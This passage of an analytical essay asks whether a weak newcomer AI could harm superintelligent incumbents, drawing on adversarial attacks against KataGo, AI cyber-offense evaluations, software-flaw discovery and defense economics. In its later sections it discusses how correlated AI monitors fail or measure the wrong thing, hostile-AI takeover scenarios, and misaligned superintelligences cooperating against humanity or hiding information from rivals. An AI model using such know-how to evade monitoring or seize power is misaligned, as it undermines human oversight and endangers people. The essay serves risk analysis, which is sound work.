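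In a second post, *How powerful AIs get cheap*, Choussat compares AI to cryptography. In 1943, the US Navy paid about $50,000 (about $1 million in today's money) for each of its codebreaking machines. By the 1990s, ordinary people could run strong encryption at home. British and American agencies had tried to keep some of the key methods secret, but academics rediscovered them within a few years. This suggests that incumbents could not keep a discovery from a newcomer just by refusing to publish it.

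Choussat also estimates when expert scientific help might become widely affordable. He starts from a calculation that training an AI to match human scientific reasoning could take about ten billion times the computing used for GPT-4, a 2023 model. On that basis, a leading company could afford the training by the early 2030s, and the price might fall to a few million dollars by about 2040. He intends the figure as a soft upper limit, and it may be far too high. Bengio and colleagues reported that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

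It is well established that a given level of AI ability is getting cheaper, and that lack of knowledge has stopped some would-be mass murderers. Choussat also expects that once AI systems do enormous amounts of basic science, they will find many ways to make cheap and extremely destructive weapons, but this is conjecture. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the similar possibility that at some level of technology, civilization would almost certainly be devastated unless it had far stronger policing and global governance.

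We can't know how many cheap weapons remain to be invented. Nuclear weapons are enormously destructive but require rare materials and large factories, and a future weapon of similar power might not need either. But cheaper technology doesn't always favor attackers. Computing has become roughly ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and in that time banks and shops have moved online despite hackers.

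Even if Choussat is right about cheap weapons, they would help the newcomer only if some of them could damage what incumbents need or value, and most of his examples kill people instead. The incumbents would also have to lack an adequate defense, but they would probably make the same discoveries first and could have the strong policing that Bostrom thought a vulnerable world would need. In a later post, Choussat himself predicted that countries without comparable AI would eventually lose their power to more advanced rivals, even if they had nuclear weapons.

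## What have AI systems shown so far about weak attackers and strong defenders?

The clearest test so far comes from the board game Go, which the program KataGo plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo. It won over 97 percent of its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat it.

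A program can beat KataGo without playing Go well. One attacking program did this by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. Human novices can easily learn to avoid the trap.

KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so it had little practice against opponents that played strangely. The attacker learned by playing against KataGo, and its training took about 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's. An earlier attacker had needed only 0.13 percent. That attacker won 99.9 percent of its games by tricking KataGo into ending them too early, but this worked only when KataGo looked ahead little or not at all. With one extra rule, KataGo won all 1,000 games against it.

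Examining more positions did much less to protect KataGo from the ring attack. In the games behind the 97 percent figure, KataGo examined about 4,000 positions before each move and the attacker examined 600. Wang and colleagues then let KataGo examine ten million, which would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The attacker still examined only 600, and it won 72 percent of 50 games.

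These results give a rough value for *m*, the number in the contest formula that sets how strongly effort determines the result. If KataGo's search counts as its defensive effort, a 2,400-fold increase in defense cut the attacker's odds of winning from about 36:1 to about 2.6:1, which implies an *m* of roughly 0.3. At that rate, KataGo would need over a thousand years per move to bring the attacker's win rate down to 1 percent. Two data points are a weak basis for this extrapolation, but they show that *m* can be low when the defender has a blind spot, because extra effort goes into studying the wrong things.

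The attacker had extensive access to KataGo. Wang's team couldn't see the internal settings of KataGo's neural network, but they could run it on any position. KataGo also stayed frozen while the attacker trained, so the attacker could lose as many practice games as it needed without KataGo learning from them.

Part of the attack worked without this access. The program beat Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs, in 6.1 and 3.5 percent of games, although it had never trained against either. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it unaided to win over 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other people have since beaten several more programs the same way, so the ring attack exploits a flaw these programs share. A newcomer that could not probe the incumbents might be able to practice on an older,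 related system and then attack the incumbents.

Professional players had used KataGo for about three years, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before.

### Repairs that did not last

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The original attacker eventually won none of 50 games against a repaired version. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50 percent more training, and it won 47 percent of its games.

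Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried harder to remove the flaw. They tested newer versions of KataGo that had trained on many more examples of the attack. They also ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then learned to defend against the attack. In case the usual kind of neural network was to blame, they built a new Go program on a different kind. They then trained new attackers against each defender.

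| Defender | Positions it examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo trained on examples of the attack, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on more examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses helped, but even the least successful attacker in the table won 42 percent of its games against an opponent that no human could beat in normal play. That attacker had used about a quarter as much computing as the defender. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring. The variations looked nearly identical to people, but a defender that had learned to stop one often lost to another. One attacker found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason.

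The nine rounds of repair did make extra effort more useful to the defender. Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh attacker with less than 5 percent of the computing used to train the defender. It won 81 percent of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when the defender examined eight times as many. That implies an *m* of about 2.2, compared with 0.3 for the original KataGo. So *m* depends on how well the defender has prepared as well as on the type of contest.

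Learning to stop known attacks took little computing. Finding new ones took 18 times as much over the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues thought a defender might become fully secure by training against a large enough collection of attacks. Incumbents could run far more than nine rounds, but they would have to think of the right attacks to practice against.

### Where Go stops being a guide

The Go results are the best evidence that a weaker AI can beat a much stronger one without catching up. They show that a system with superhuman skill can still make mistakes that a beginner could exploit. But the newcomer would face several difficulties that Wang's program didn't.

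A newcomer could not expect an incumbent to stay unchanged while it practiced its attack, as KataGo did. KataGo cannot notice that it has lost the same way a hundred times, or look for the cause. A person in its position would become suspicious after a few games, and a superintelligent incumbent should do so sooner. The attacker also lost nearly all of its early practice games, but a newcomer might get only one attempt, because it could lose its warehouse if it attacked the incumbents and failed.

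KataGo also had to play by the rules of Go, whereas incumbents could refuse to engage, unplug their opponent or ask a different program to check their moves. They could also use several systems with different weaknesses, although the Go programs show that systems with different designs can share a flaw if their training was similar.

The gap in computing was small, too. Training the defender took about 7 times as much computing as training the ring attacker (the 14 percent figure) and nearly 800 times as much as training the earlier attacker (0.13 percent). Even incumbents limited to Earth's present energy supply outmatched the warehouse 20 million to one. At that ratio, Wang's team would have had a little over a minute on a single chip to train their attacker. This comparison may understate the warehouse's chances, because the computing needed to find a flaw depends on how well hidden the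 flaw is, which may have little to do with the defender's training budget. Nobody has tested an attacker at anything close to that ratio.

### Strong attackers against a network that didn't fight back

The newcomer's situation would be more like computer security than a board game. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Specialists spent five months designing and building the network, which had much stronger security than AISI's earlier simulations and, unlike them, no planted weak path for AI models to find.

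OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 attempts. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that finished. The typical attempt took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

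The test made several things easier for the attackers. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI responded to signs of an intrusion. A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons. The network was small and had no real users.

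These results are for frontier attackers, not weak ones. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest AI models in the world, and it was attacking a fixed network designed by people. The newcomer would be a weaker AI facing superintelligent defenders. The low price doesn't make Astra a weak attacker, because the $168 covered running the model but not the enormous investment behind it.

One result counts against the newcomer. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time, so a fairly small difference in ability separated complete failure from complete success. That suggests a high *m* in the contest formula, so a weak attacker would gain little from extra attempts.

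A live defender could have changed the outcome, because the attacker was inside the network for fifteen hours and the logs could have revealed the intrusion. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, August 2026) describes two simulated attacks by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA's testers got into both targets. A water facility quickly detected the intrusion and blocked it, but a government organization received security alerts and failed to act on them.

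The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. AISI described Zero Energy as hardened, so the two organizations may define the term differently. Any difference matters because incumbents would presumably harden their systems at least as thoroughly as any human company does.

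### How far behind are the weaker models?

Some AI models are open-weight, which means anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. They are the nearest thing today to an AI that a group of engineers could run in a warehouse. The strongest models are nearly all closed, so the lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long only the leaders have a new ability.

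The best open-weight models are months behind closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that in mid-2026 they matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar lag using a different measure and a newer model, GLM-5.3. For general AI ability, the research organization Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

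When the leading models are improving quickly, a model only a few months behind can be much less capable. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release it for download. In one test, a simulated 32-step attack on a deliberately vulnerable network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5 (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first AI to complete it only three months earlier.

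The difference was larger when the models had to turn known flaws into working attacks. The Decoder reported that the leading US models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. An attacker that only partly breaks in may still do some damage, but it is unlikely to get anything it could use to make demands.

Open-weight models are much cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with a closed model. But the extra attempts wouldn't help if the model wasn't capable of getting past a particular step, and DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as a closed model seven months older.

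If the lag stayed at four to seven months, people could download a model able to break into Zero Energy by around the middle of 2027. AISI cautioned that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability. It also noted that a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have copies. The lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models a short head start. How far incumbents could use a much longer head start is a separate question.

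None of this measures a gap like the one between the newcomer and the incumbents. The companies behind the best open-weight models have large budgets, expert staff and many chips, so they are more like a runner-up than like the newcomer.

### Can small models find what large ones find?

Finding a flaw may take much less ability than building an attack around it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described several old software flaws the model had discovered. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave the relevant pieces of code to eight smaller and cheaper models, and all of them recognized a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system. One was a small open-weight model that cost 11 cents per million tokens, the chunks of text a language model processes.

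A second flaw, which went unnoticed in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, was harder. Only one of the eight models explained it fully, and another labeled the code secure. The best-performing model also varied by task. A model that identified the first flaw perfectly could miss the second entirely.

Fort helped the small models a great deal by finding the right code for them first. Many of them also raised false alarms. When Fort showed six of the models a corrected version of the FreeBSD code three times each, three reported a flaw every time and only one was right every time. Fort works for AISLE, which sells AI security tools and so benefits if customers believe that a good surrounding system matters more than an expensive model.

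False alarms about software flaws could be a bigger problem for a newcomer than for a software company. A company can take its time checking each suspected flaw on its own machines. A newcomer with no copy of the incumbents' software could only check by trying the flaw on the incumbents, and each failed attempt might reveal the newcomer.

Fort's company, AISLE, later removed some of the help. Its *System Over Model* describes a simple program that used small models to scan whole codebases without being told where to look. The program repeatedly found the same FreeBSD flaw, along with new ones that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. Fort's earlier tests had stopped short of complete attacks, and none of the small models had proposed the method that made Mythos's attack work.

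The most useful test of whether a weaker newcomer could be a threat would begin with a frontier model searching some software thoroughly and people fixing every flaw it found. A much smaller model would then search for the remaining flaws. The search that found the new FreeBSD flaws comes closest to this, because Mythos had already examined FreeBSD. But Anthropic had not published everything Mythos found, and there is no sign that Mythos had tried to find every flaw. If small models kept finding serious flaws after much larger ones had searched exhaustively, the case that a weaker newcomer could threaten incumbents would be considerably stronger.

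Good supporting software can make up for some lack of ability. The consulting firm Booz Allen had nine American and nine Chinese models attack a realistic company network without human guidance. Seventeen got into the network, but only Claude Mythos completed the full attack (Booz Allen, *The Offensive Frontier*, 2026). According to Constantin's *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026), the 15th-ranked model matched the leader when Booz Allen gave it an attack harness, which is software that connects a model to tools and memory.

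That result is striking for anyone who ranks threats by model quality alone. The engineers in the warehouse could write such software themselves, or ask the newcomer to. But Booz Allen ranked the models without harnesses, so it compared a weak model with good tools to a strong model with almost none. Incumbents would have good tools too. Booz Allen also sells cybersecurity services and used its results to argue for more spending on them.

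### Defenders have been searching too

An AI that can find software flaws can help defenders as well as attackers. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, to test whether AI systems could find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the seven competing systems examined 54 million lines of code into which the organizers had inserted flaws. Together they found 54 of the inserted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not known about, and produced repairs for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task.

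The contest had no attackers, so it measured how well defenders could work undisturbed. The systems missed some of the inserted flaws and could not repair all the ones they found. But $152 is little to pay for work that had usually required a scarce specialist, and AI has improved a great deal since. Fort reported that AISLE's system had found more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 software projects. These included all twelve flaws fixed in one security release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. If software behaves as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of zero-days, more thorough searches of this kind should help defenders more.

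A case in October 2026 tested this outside the laboratory. PHP is a programming language that runs on an estimated 70 percent of websites. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit it and found two critical flaws, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The developers released emergency fixes on October 21. A very large number of websites shared these flaws, and defenders found them before attackers did.

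The fixes did not end the danger, because word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. Once a fix is public, attackers can also compare the old and new code to find the flaw. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into vulnerable decoy servers set up by a researcher, according to SC Media UK, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

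The defense succeeded, but large organizations suffered losses by restricting their own services for fear of an attack that had not reached them. A newcomer could impose some losses in the same way, by giving the incumbents good reason to shut something down. The PHP defenders also had the advantage of finding the flaws themselves. If an attacker had found the flaws first and kept quiet, the defenders would have had no time to prepare.

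### Fixes that arrive late

A strong defender's fix protects only the machines that have it. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw. Many victims had not installed it two months later, when the WannaCry worm used the flaw to infect over 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The worm disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, which had to cancel thousands of appointments.

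*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls the victims of such attacks "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install fixes. Some of them may have reasonably assumed that nobody would bother to attack them. AI makes that assumption less safe by making each attack cheaper, so that smaller and less profitable targets become worthwhile. It also helps attackers build an attack sooner after a flaw becomes public, so an organization that learned to update as quickly as today's best defenders could still be too slow.

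The best argument that a fairly weak attacker could do real damage in the near future is that it can choose a target, such as a hospital or a water company, that hasn't adopted the strongest defense anyone has built.

AI incumbents might not have the same trouble. Most of the delay comes from people with tight budgets and other things to do, whereas an incumbent could send a fix to every machine it controls within minutes. But updating quickly is also risky. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. An incumbent that skipped testing could disable its own machines in the same way, but testing each fix before installing it everywhere would give an attacker time to exploit the flaw.

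Some machines are also hard to update at all. The controllers in a power station or chemical plant may run for decades, and operators often can't change the controllers' software without stopping the plant. A superintelligent incumbent that inherited such controllers from humans might be most vulnerable there until it replaced them.

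## Could superior systems defend against everything a newcomer might try?

To do lasting harm, the newcomer would have to obtain computing power and materials, prepare without anyone noticing, find a flaw that hasn't been fixed, hit something that has no backup, and cause damage that the incumbent can't repair. The incumbent could defend itself at each of these stages, with greater intelligence helping every time, so it would not have to rely on software updates alone.

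### Five chances to stop an attack

Incumbents that run the factories and ports decide who gets new chips, and any chips a newcomer has stockpiled will eventually wear out. Governments already restrict materials such as uranium, but they don't always know which materials to restrict. An incumbent that had worked out every practical way of making a weapon could restrict the one ingredient that every method requires and leave other trade alone. Such restrictions would do little against weapons made from common materials or from a few thousand lines of code.

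Preparations are also hard to hide. A one-megawatt warehouse uses about as much electricity as 800 American homes, so whoever runs the power station can see it. Human intelligence services have often collected the signs of a coming attack but failed to put them together in time. Incumbents with millions of copies could quickly read everything they collected. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give a hypothetical example of a trading program 20 seconds away from breaking a safety limit. A monitor checking ten times a second notices the problem after about 3.5 seconds. By the same formula, a monitor checking every 30 seconds would need more than 17 minutes.

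AI already finds software flaws for both defenders and attackers. A more capable defender could also prove that whole classes of flaw are absent. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished such a proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. The work took about 20 person-years. An incumbent could presumably do the same for far larger programs. But a proof covers only what people thought to specify, and it usually depends on the hardware working correctly.

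If an attack succeeds anyway, spares limit the damage. If an attack has a 10 percent chance of destroying each of ten sites, independently of the others, the chance that it destroys all ten is one in ten billion. But spares that stay connected may not fail independently. In 2017, the NotPetya malware wiped all but one of the about 150 servers that the shipping company Maersk used to manage its network. The servers were backups for one another, and the one in Ghana survived only because a power cut had knocked it offline. Maersk rebuilt its network from that machine. An incumbent could keep some copies offline on purpose, and it could redesign a damaged factory instead of waiting for a supplier to send the old parts.

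Together, these five defenses could be very strong even if none is remarkable alone. If each stops 99 of every 100 attacks that reach it, and they fail independently, one attack in ten billion gets past all five. That is lower than the one-in-a-billion risk that Christiano thought an advanced civilization could achieve using a trillionth of its resources. But if there is a one-in-10,000 chance that a single cause disables all five at once, the risk is about a million times higher.

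### A head start on each danger

Incumbents would usually have time to prepare, because they would meet each dangerous capability before the newcomer did. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why this can remain true even as AI gets cheaper. Training a program to 93 percent accuracy on a standard image-recognition test cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. Falling costs let more people reach any given level of performance, but they also let every budget buy better performance. The paper calls these the access effect and the performance effect. Because of the performance effect, the biggest spender stays ahead and discovers most new capabilities first.

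The length of the head start depends on how fast costs fall. If the cost of a capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, and the incumbents spend *R* times as much on training as the newcomer, the newcomer gets the capability log *R* / log *g* years later. The cost of the image program fell nearly fourfold a year. At exactly fourfold, the head start would be:

| Incumbents' spending ÷ newcomer's | Head start |
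|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 years |
| 1 million | 10 years |
| 20 million (Earth's present energy supply against a megawatt) | 12 years |
| 4 × 10²⁰ (the Sun's output against a megawatt) | 34 years |

Every thousandfold increase in the incumbents' advantage adds only five years. That is a long time for systems that think much faster than people, although they might need much of it to build things.

These figures assume that everyone's spending stays constant, everyone benefits equally from new methods, and nobody can use a model they didn't train. Pilz and colleagues then relax each assumption. Leading companies have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their methods secret, which lengthens the head start. But the head start on a model's abilities ends if the leader publishes the model's parameters or someone steals them. Incumbents that made all the chips could keep better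 hardware from the warehouse, and they would have little reason to publish anything.

A head start is less useful once extra performance stops mattering. Programs that recognize handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one has almost no advantage. If designing a certain toxin is similar, the newcomer's design could eventually be as good as the incumbents'. The incumbents could still run many more copies of their AI to look for an antidote, but there may not be one. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model designed.

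If no defense against a weapon is possible, the incumbents can use time to prepare only to keep the newcomer from getting the weapon or to move what they value out of reach.

### Do weapons come with countermeasures?

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks people underrate defense. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has an ending in which a hostile AI secretly infects nearly everyone with engineered diseases, then triggers the diseases with a chemical spray. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objected that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everybody else's defenses hardly improve. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. If one AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-best AI could put air filters and virus sensors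 in buildings.

He roughly estimated that cleaner air might cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, prompt warnings to infected people threefold, and simple immune boosters by a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so with that reduction each case would lead to at most one more, and outbreaks would stop growing. These are guesses about defenses that hardly anyone has installed, and an engineered disease might spread more easily than measles.

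Buterin also expects developers to eventually use AI to find all the serious bugs in a program before they release it. Some bugs would remain where people can't say exactly what they want, or where nobody cares much about security, but he thinks neither problem applies to keeping an attacker out of a life-support system.

His argument was meant to show that weaker defenders could survive a stronger attacker. It is much more persuasive here, where the incumbents are defending and are also the stronger side. He concluded that defense is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else, but in this case the defender is the one ahead. He also told 80,000 Hours that if all AI systems grow exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if the growth rate itself increases, a small lead gets bigger.

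Buterin hoped that a good chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position, since it would have a lot to lose. This part of the argument doesn't apply to the newcomer, which has only a warehouse and may as well gamble if it expects the incumbents to confiscate that anyway.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that protecting targets is better than hunting attackers, but said it isn't always feasible. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't put everyone in body armor. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. Being able to build a defense doesn't guarantee that anyone will build it in time. This is a serious objection to relying on human institutions, but a weaker one to relying on incumbents that could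 assign a million copies of themselves to the job.

### Byrnes's reasons for pessimism

The AI researcher Steve Byrnes expected defense to fail much more often. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argued that in many scenarios, powerful and well-behaved artificial general intelligences (AGIs) would fail to stop dangerous ones. AGIs are AI systems with abilities as broad as a person's.

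His first reason was that attack can be easier than defense. Whether it is depends on the weapon and the target, so the reason still applies when the defenders are AI systems. A more capable defender may find a cheaper countermeasure, but only if one is physically possible.

Another reason was that humans may not trust good AGIs enough to let them do what defense requires. Incumbents that already hold power don't need anyone's permission, which also removes most of his worry that responsible people would be reluctant to use AGIs aggressively. But incumbents that care about human freedom could still be somewhat reluctant. They might refuse to search every warehouse, which would help the newcomer.

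Byrnes also thought that defenders might lack resources. This is implausible for incumbents with millions of times as much energy as the newcomer, unless they took power recently and need nearly all their resources to deal with rivals or make repairs.

Lastly, he argued that defenders would have to stop bad AGIs from being created. The options he considered included forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI, and relying on friendly AGIs that would not accept human correction. He thought people were unlikely to do such things, which is discouraging for human defenders. Entrenched incumbents could do them easily, so in their case his argument mostly describes what they would do about the warehouse.

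### One flaw in every copy

A flaw shared by several defenses is probably the most serious remaining difficulty, because it could defeat them all at once. If the same AI watches the warehouse, checks the software and guards the backups, an input that fools it in one job may fool it in all of them.

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve, studied large groups of AI agents built on one underlying model. As a group grows, its members' separate mistakes average out, but any mistake they share does not. For *N* monitors whose errors have correlation *r*, the variance of the average error, compared with that of a single monitor, is

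*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*

If *r* is 0.1, ten monitors reduce the variance to 19 percent of a single monitor's, and a thousand reduce it to just over 10 percent. Adding more monitors can't bring it below 10 percent, so a million copies reduce it no more than ten independent monitors would.

Monitors can also all measure the wrong thing. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, every monitor counts how many files a coding agent deletes, but none checks which files. If the agent deletes the usual number but switches from scratch files to the main product, adding more monitors of this kind would not detect the change.

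A shared system also attracts attackers. Suppose that finding a flaw in software that everyone uses costs 1,000 units more than breaking into one machine, and that each machine is worth one unit to the attacker. In this model, the shared software becomes the better target once slightly more than 1,000 machines run it. An incumbent with millions of identical copies would far exceed that number.

A superior system could divide its copies into sealed groups. With ten groups of equal size, an attack that starts in one could reach at most a tenth of the copies. This fails if the attacker can get into every group, for example because all the groups use the same passwords. Sealing off the technical connections also isn't enough if copies in different groups still talk to each other, because a compromised copy might persuade the others to do something harmful.

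Making the copies different from one another could keep a single flaw from defeating them all, but several different Go programs fell to the same trick. Nagaraj and Lee also show that agents with nothing in common could fail together if they defer to one another more under stress, although they acknowledge that no experiment has tested whether AI agents do so. An incumbent might also hold back from making its copies different because a copy that thinks differently could develop different goals and become a rival.

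### Who pays for the shared defense?

Several incumbents would be less likely to share a flaw than a million copies of one, but each might leave part of the defense to the others. Nagaraj and Lee model institutions where a breach at one can spread to the rest. Each spends on protection to reduce its own losses and ignores the losses it would pass on to others. If a breach at any one of ten incumbents hurt the other nine as badly as the one breached, each would choose only a tenth of the protection that would be best for the group.

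In this model, each institution's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do, so promises to cooperate would not change its incentives. The solutions are to cut the connections between institutions or to impose a minimum standard. Governments can impose standards on banks, but rival incumbents would need a way to enforce an agreement among themselves. Each might also worry that a shared inspection system would expose its secrets.

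The incumbents might be good at making agreements with each other. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Lukas Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences would probably be willing and able to cooperate against humanity. Another commenter wondered whether one of them might instead ally with humans against its rivals. An incumbent that wanted to use the newcomer as a weapon against a competitor could hide the warehouse from the others. They would then no longer have a large advantage over the system doing the hiding.

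These problems hardly matter for a very cheap defense, since one incumbent could pay for all of it. They matter more for defenses that have to be in place everywhere, such as fixes to software that all the incumbents run.

### Attacks nobody has thought of

The newcomer might also discover a kind of attack that the incumbents had never considered. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, points out that no theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer might discover. Forecasts based on past progress can be badly wrong. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of the best predictions of the hardest protein structures rose from about 14 to 32 percent. The paper estimates that, at that rate, it would have taken until the 2070s to match the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold reached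 in 2020.

AI also makes it affordable to try ideas that will probably fail. Generous and colleagues estimate that a team of half a dozen mathematicians might cost a million dollars per new idea for breaking codes by factoring large numbers. AI agents could generate and test a thousand algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. If checking whether an idea works is cheap, an attacker can try an enormous number of ideas and needs only one to succeed.

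Incumbents could run the same search on a much larger scale. If they search a million times as fast, and both sides search at random, the newcomer has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding any particular weapon first. With a thousand undiscovered weapons, its chance of finding at least one first is about one in a thousand. But real searches aren't random. A newcomer with an unusual design might find some ideas more easily than the incumbents do, just as a program that played Go poorly found a trick that professionals had missed.

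Even if the incumbents find the weapon first, they still need time to respond to it. Generous and colleagues note that the first of America's Columbia-class submarines takes about eleven years to build, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take ten. Automated factories would be faster, but the incumbents might still need months or years to change equipment around the world.

The most useful defenses against an unforeseen attack don't depend on how it works. A spare factory on another continent helps after a fire, a bomb or sabotage nobody had imagined. Distance has the same advantage, except against threats such as malicious software and vacuum decay.

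### Catching an attack or making it impossible

Nagaraj and Lee argue formally that prevention can protect against irreversible losses across a whole system, but better detection cannot. They use "prevention" to mean taking away an agent's ability to do the harmful thing, and "detection" to mean noticing and responding while the agent runs.

The proof begins with a single agent and measures its risk by the average loss in the worst 1 percent of its sessions. Suppose 0.59 percent of sessions end in a catastrophe that costs at least $50,000. Even if detection eliminated every other kind of loss, the worst 1 percent of sessions would still lose nearly $30,000 on average. If the owner can accept only $2,500, no amount of spending on detection would reach that target. The proof assumes that detection and repair have no effect on the catastrophe, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the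 assumption.

A second proof deals with timing. Irreversible acts happen at random, at an average rate Λ, and the chance of at least one during a period *T* is

1 − e^(−Λ*T*)

If such an act happens on average once per thousand years, the chance of at least one in a century is about 9.5 percent, however many monitors are watching. Prevention that cut the rate tenfold would lower that chance to about 1 percent. This assumes, crucially, that the act takes no time, so nobody can interrupt it, and also that the rate depends only on what the agent is able to do.

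Nagaraj and Lee say detection does help, however, if the act takes longer than the monitors need to notice and respond. For example, a bank may delay a large payment so that someone can cancel it. The paper counts the delay itself as prevention, because it changes what the agent can do.

Most of what the newcomer might try would take time. If it began enriching uranium, for example, incumbents that spotted the work could seize the equipment before there was a weapon. Monitoring is therefore still useful despite the theorem. The theorem applies best to an attack that looks harmless until it is over, such as a message that exploits a common flaw within milliseconds. To stop such an attack, the incumbents would have to fix the flaw or cut the connection beforehand.

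Detection can also push an attacker toward methods that nobody can detect. Suppose an attacker splits a fixed amount of effort between a detectable method and an undetectable one that initially work equally well. In one version of Nagaraj and Lee's model, if better detection halves the return on the detectable method, the attacker moves from an even split to putting 80 percent of its effort into the undetectable one. Harm from the undetectable method rises by 26 percent, but total harm falls by 21 percent. Better detection is still worthwhile in this example, unless the undetectable attacks are the only ones the incumbents can't recover from.

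The paper's parameters are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real systems. It also concludes that a defender with a fixed budget should spend nothing on detection once the attacker is capable enough. A newcomer far weaker than the incumbents would probably not be that capable.

### When does the remaining risk become negligible?

The remaining risk could be tiny for an incumbent that had spread beyond the reach of any single attack, kept offline spares with different designs, and either blocked fast, irreversible attacks or slowed them enough to interrupt. Several incumbents would also need an enforceable agreement about defense. They would not have to predict every attack, because spares and distance would limit the harm from many unforeseen ones.

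The risk would be much larger for an incumbent that still ran on machinery inherited from humans, or one whose copies all shared the same design. An incumbent that valued something irreplaceable on Earth, such as the people there, could face a serious risk even if its own survival were secure. The danger would be greatest if there were no defense against a weapon that required only common materials, since the incumbents would then have to watch everyone who might build it, without ever failing.

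Over long periods, a small risk is negligible only if it keeps shrinking. If the chance of serious damage stayed at one in a million per year, the chance of it happening at least once in a million years would be about 63 percent. If the chance started at the same level but halved every century, the total risk over all future time would be about one in 5,000, with half of that in the first century.

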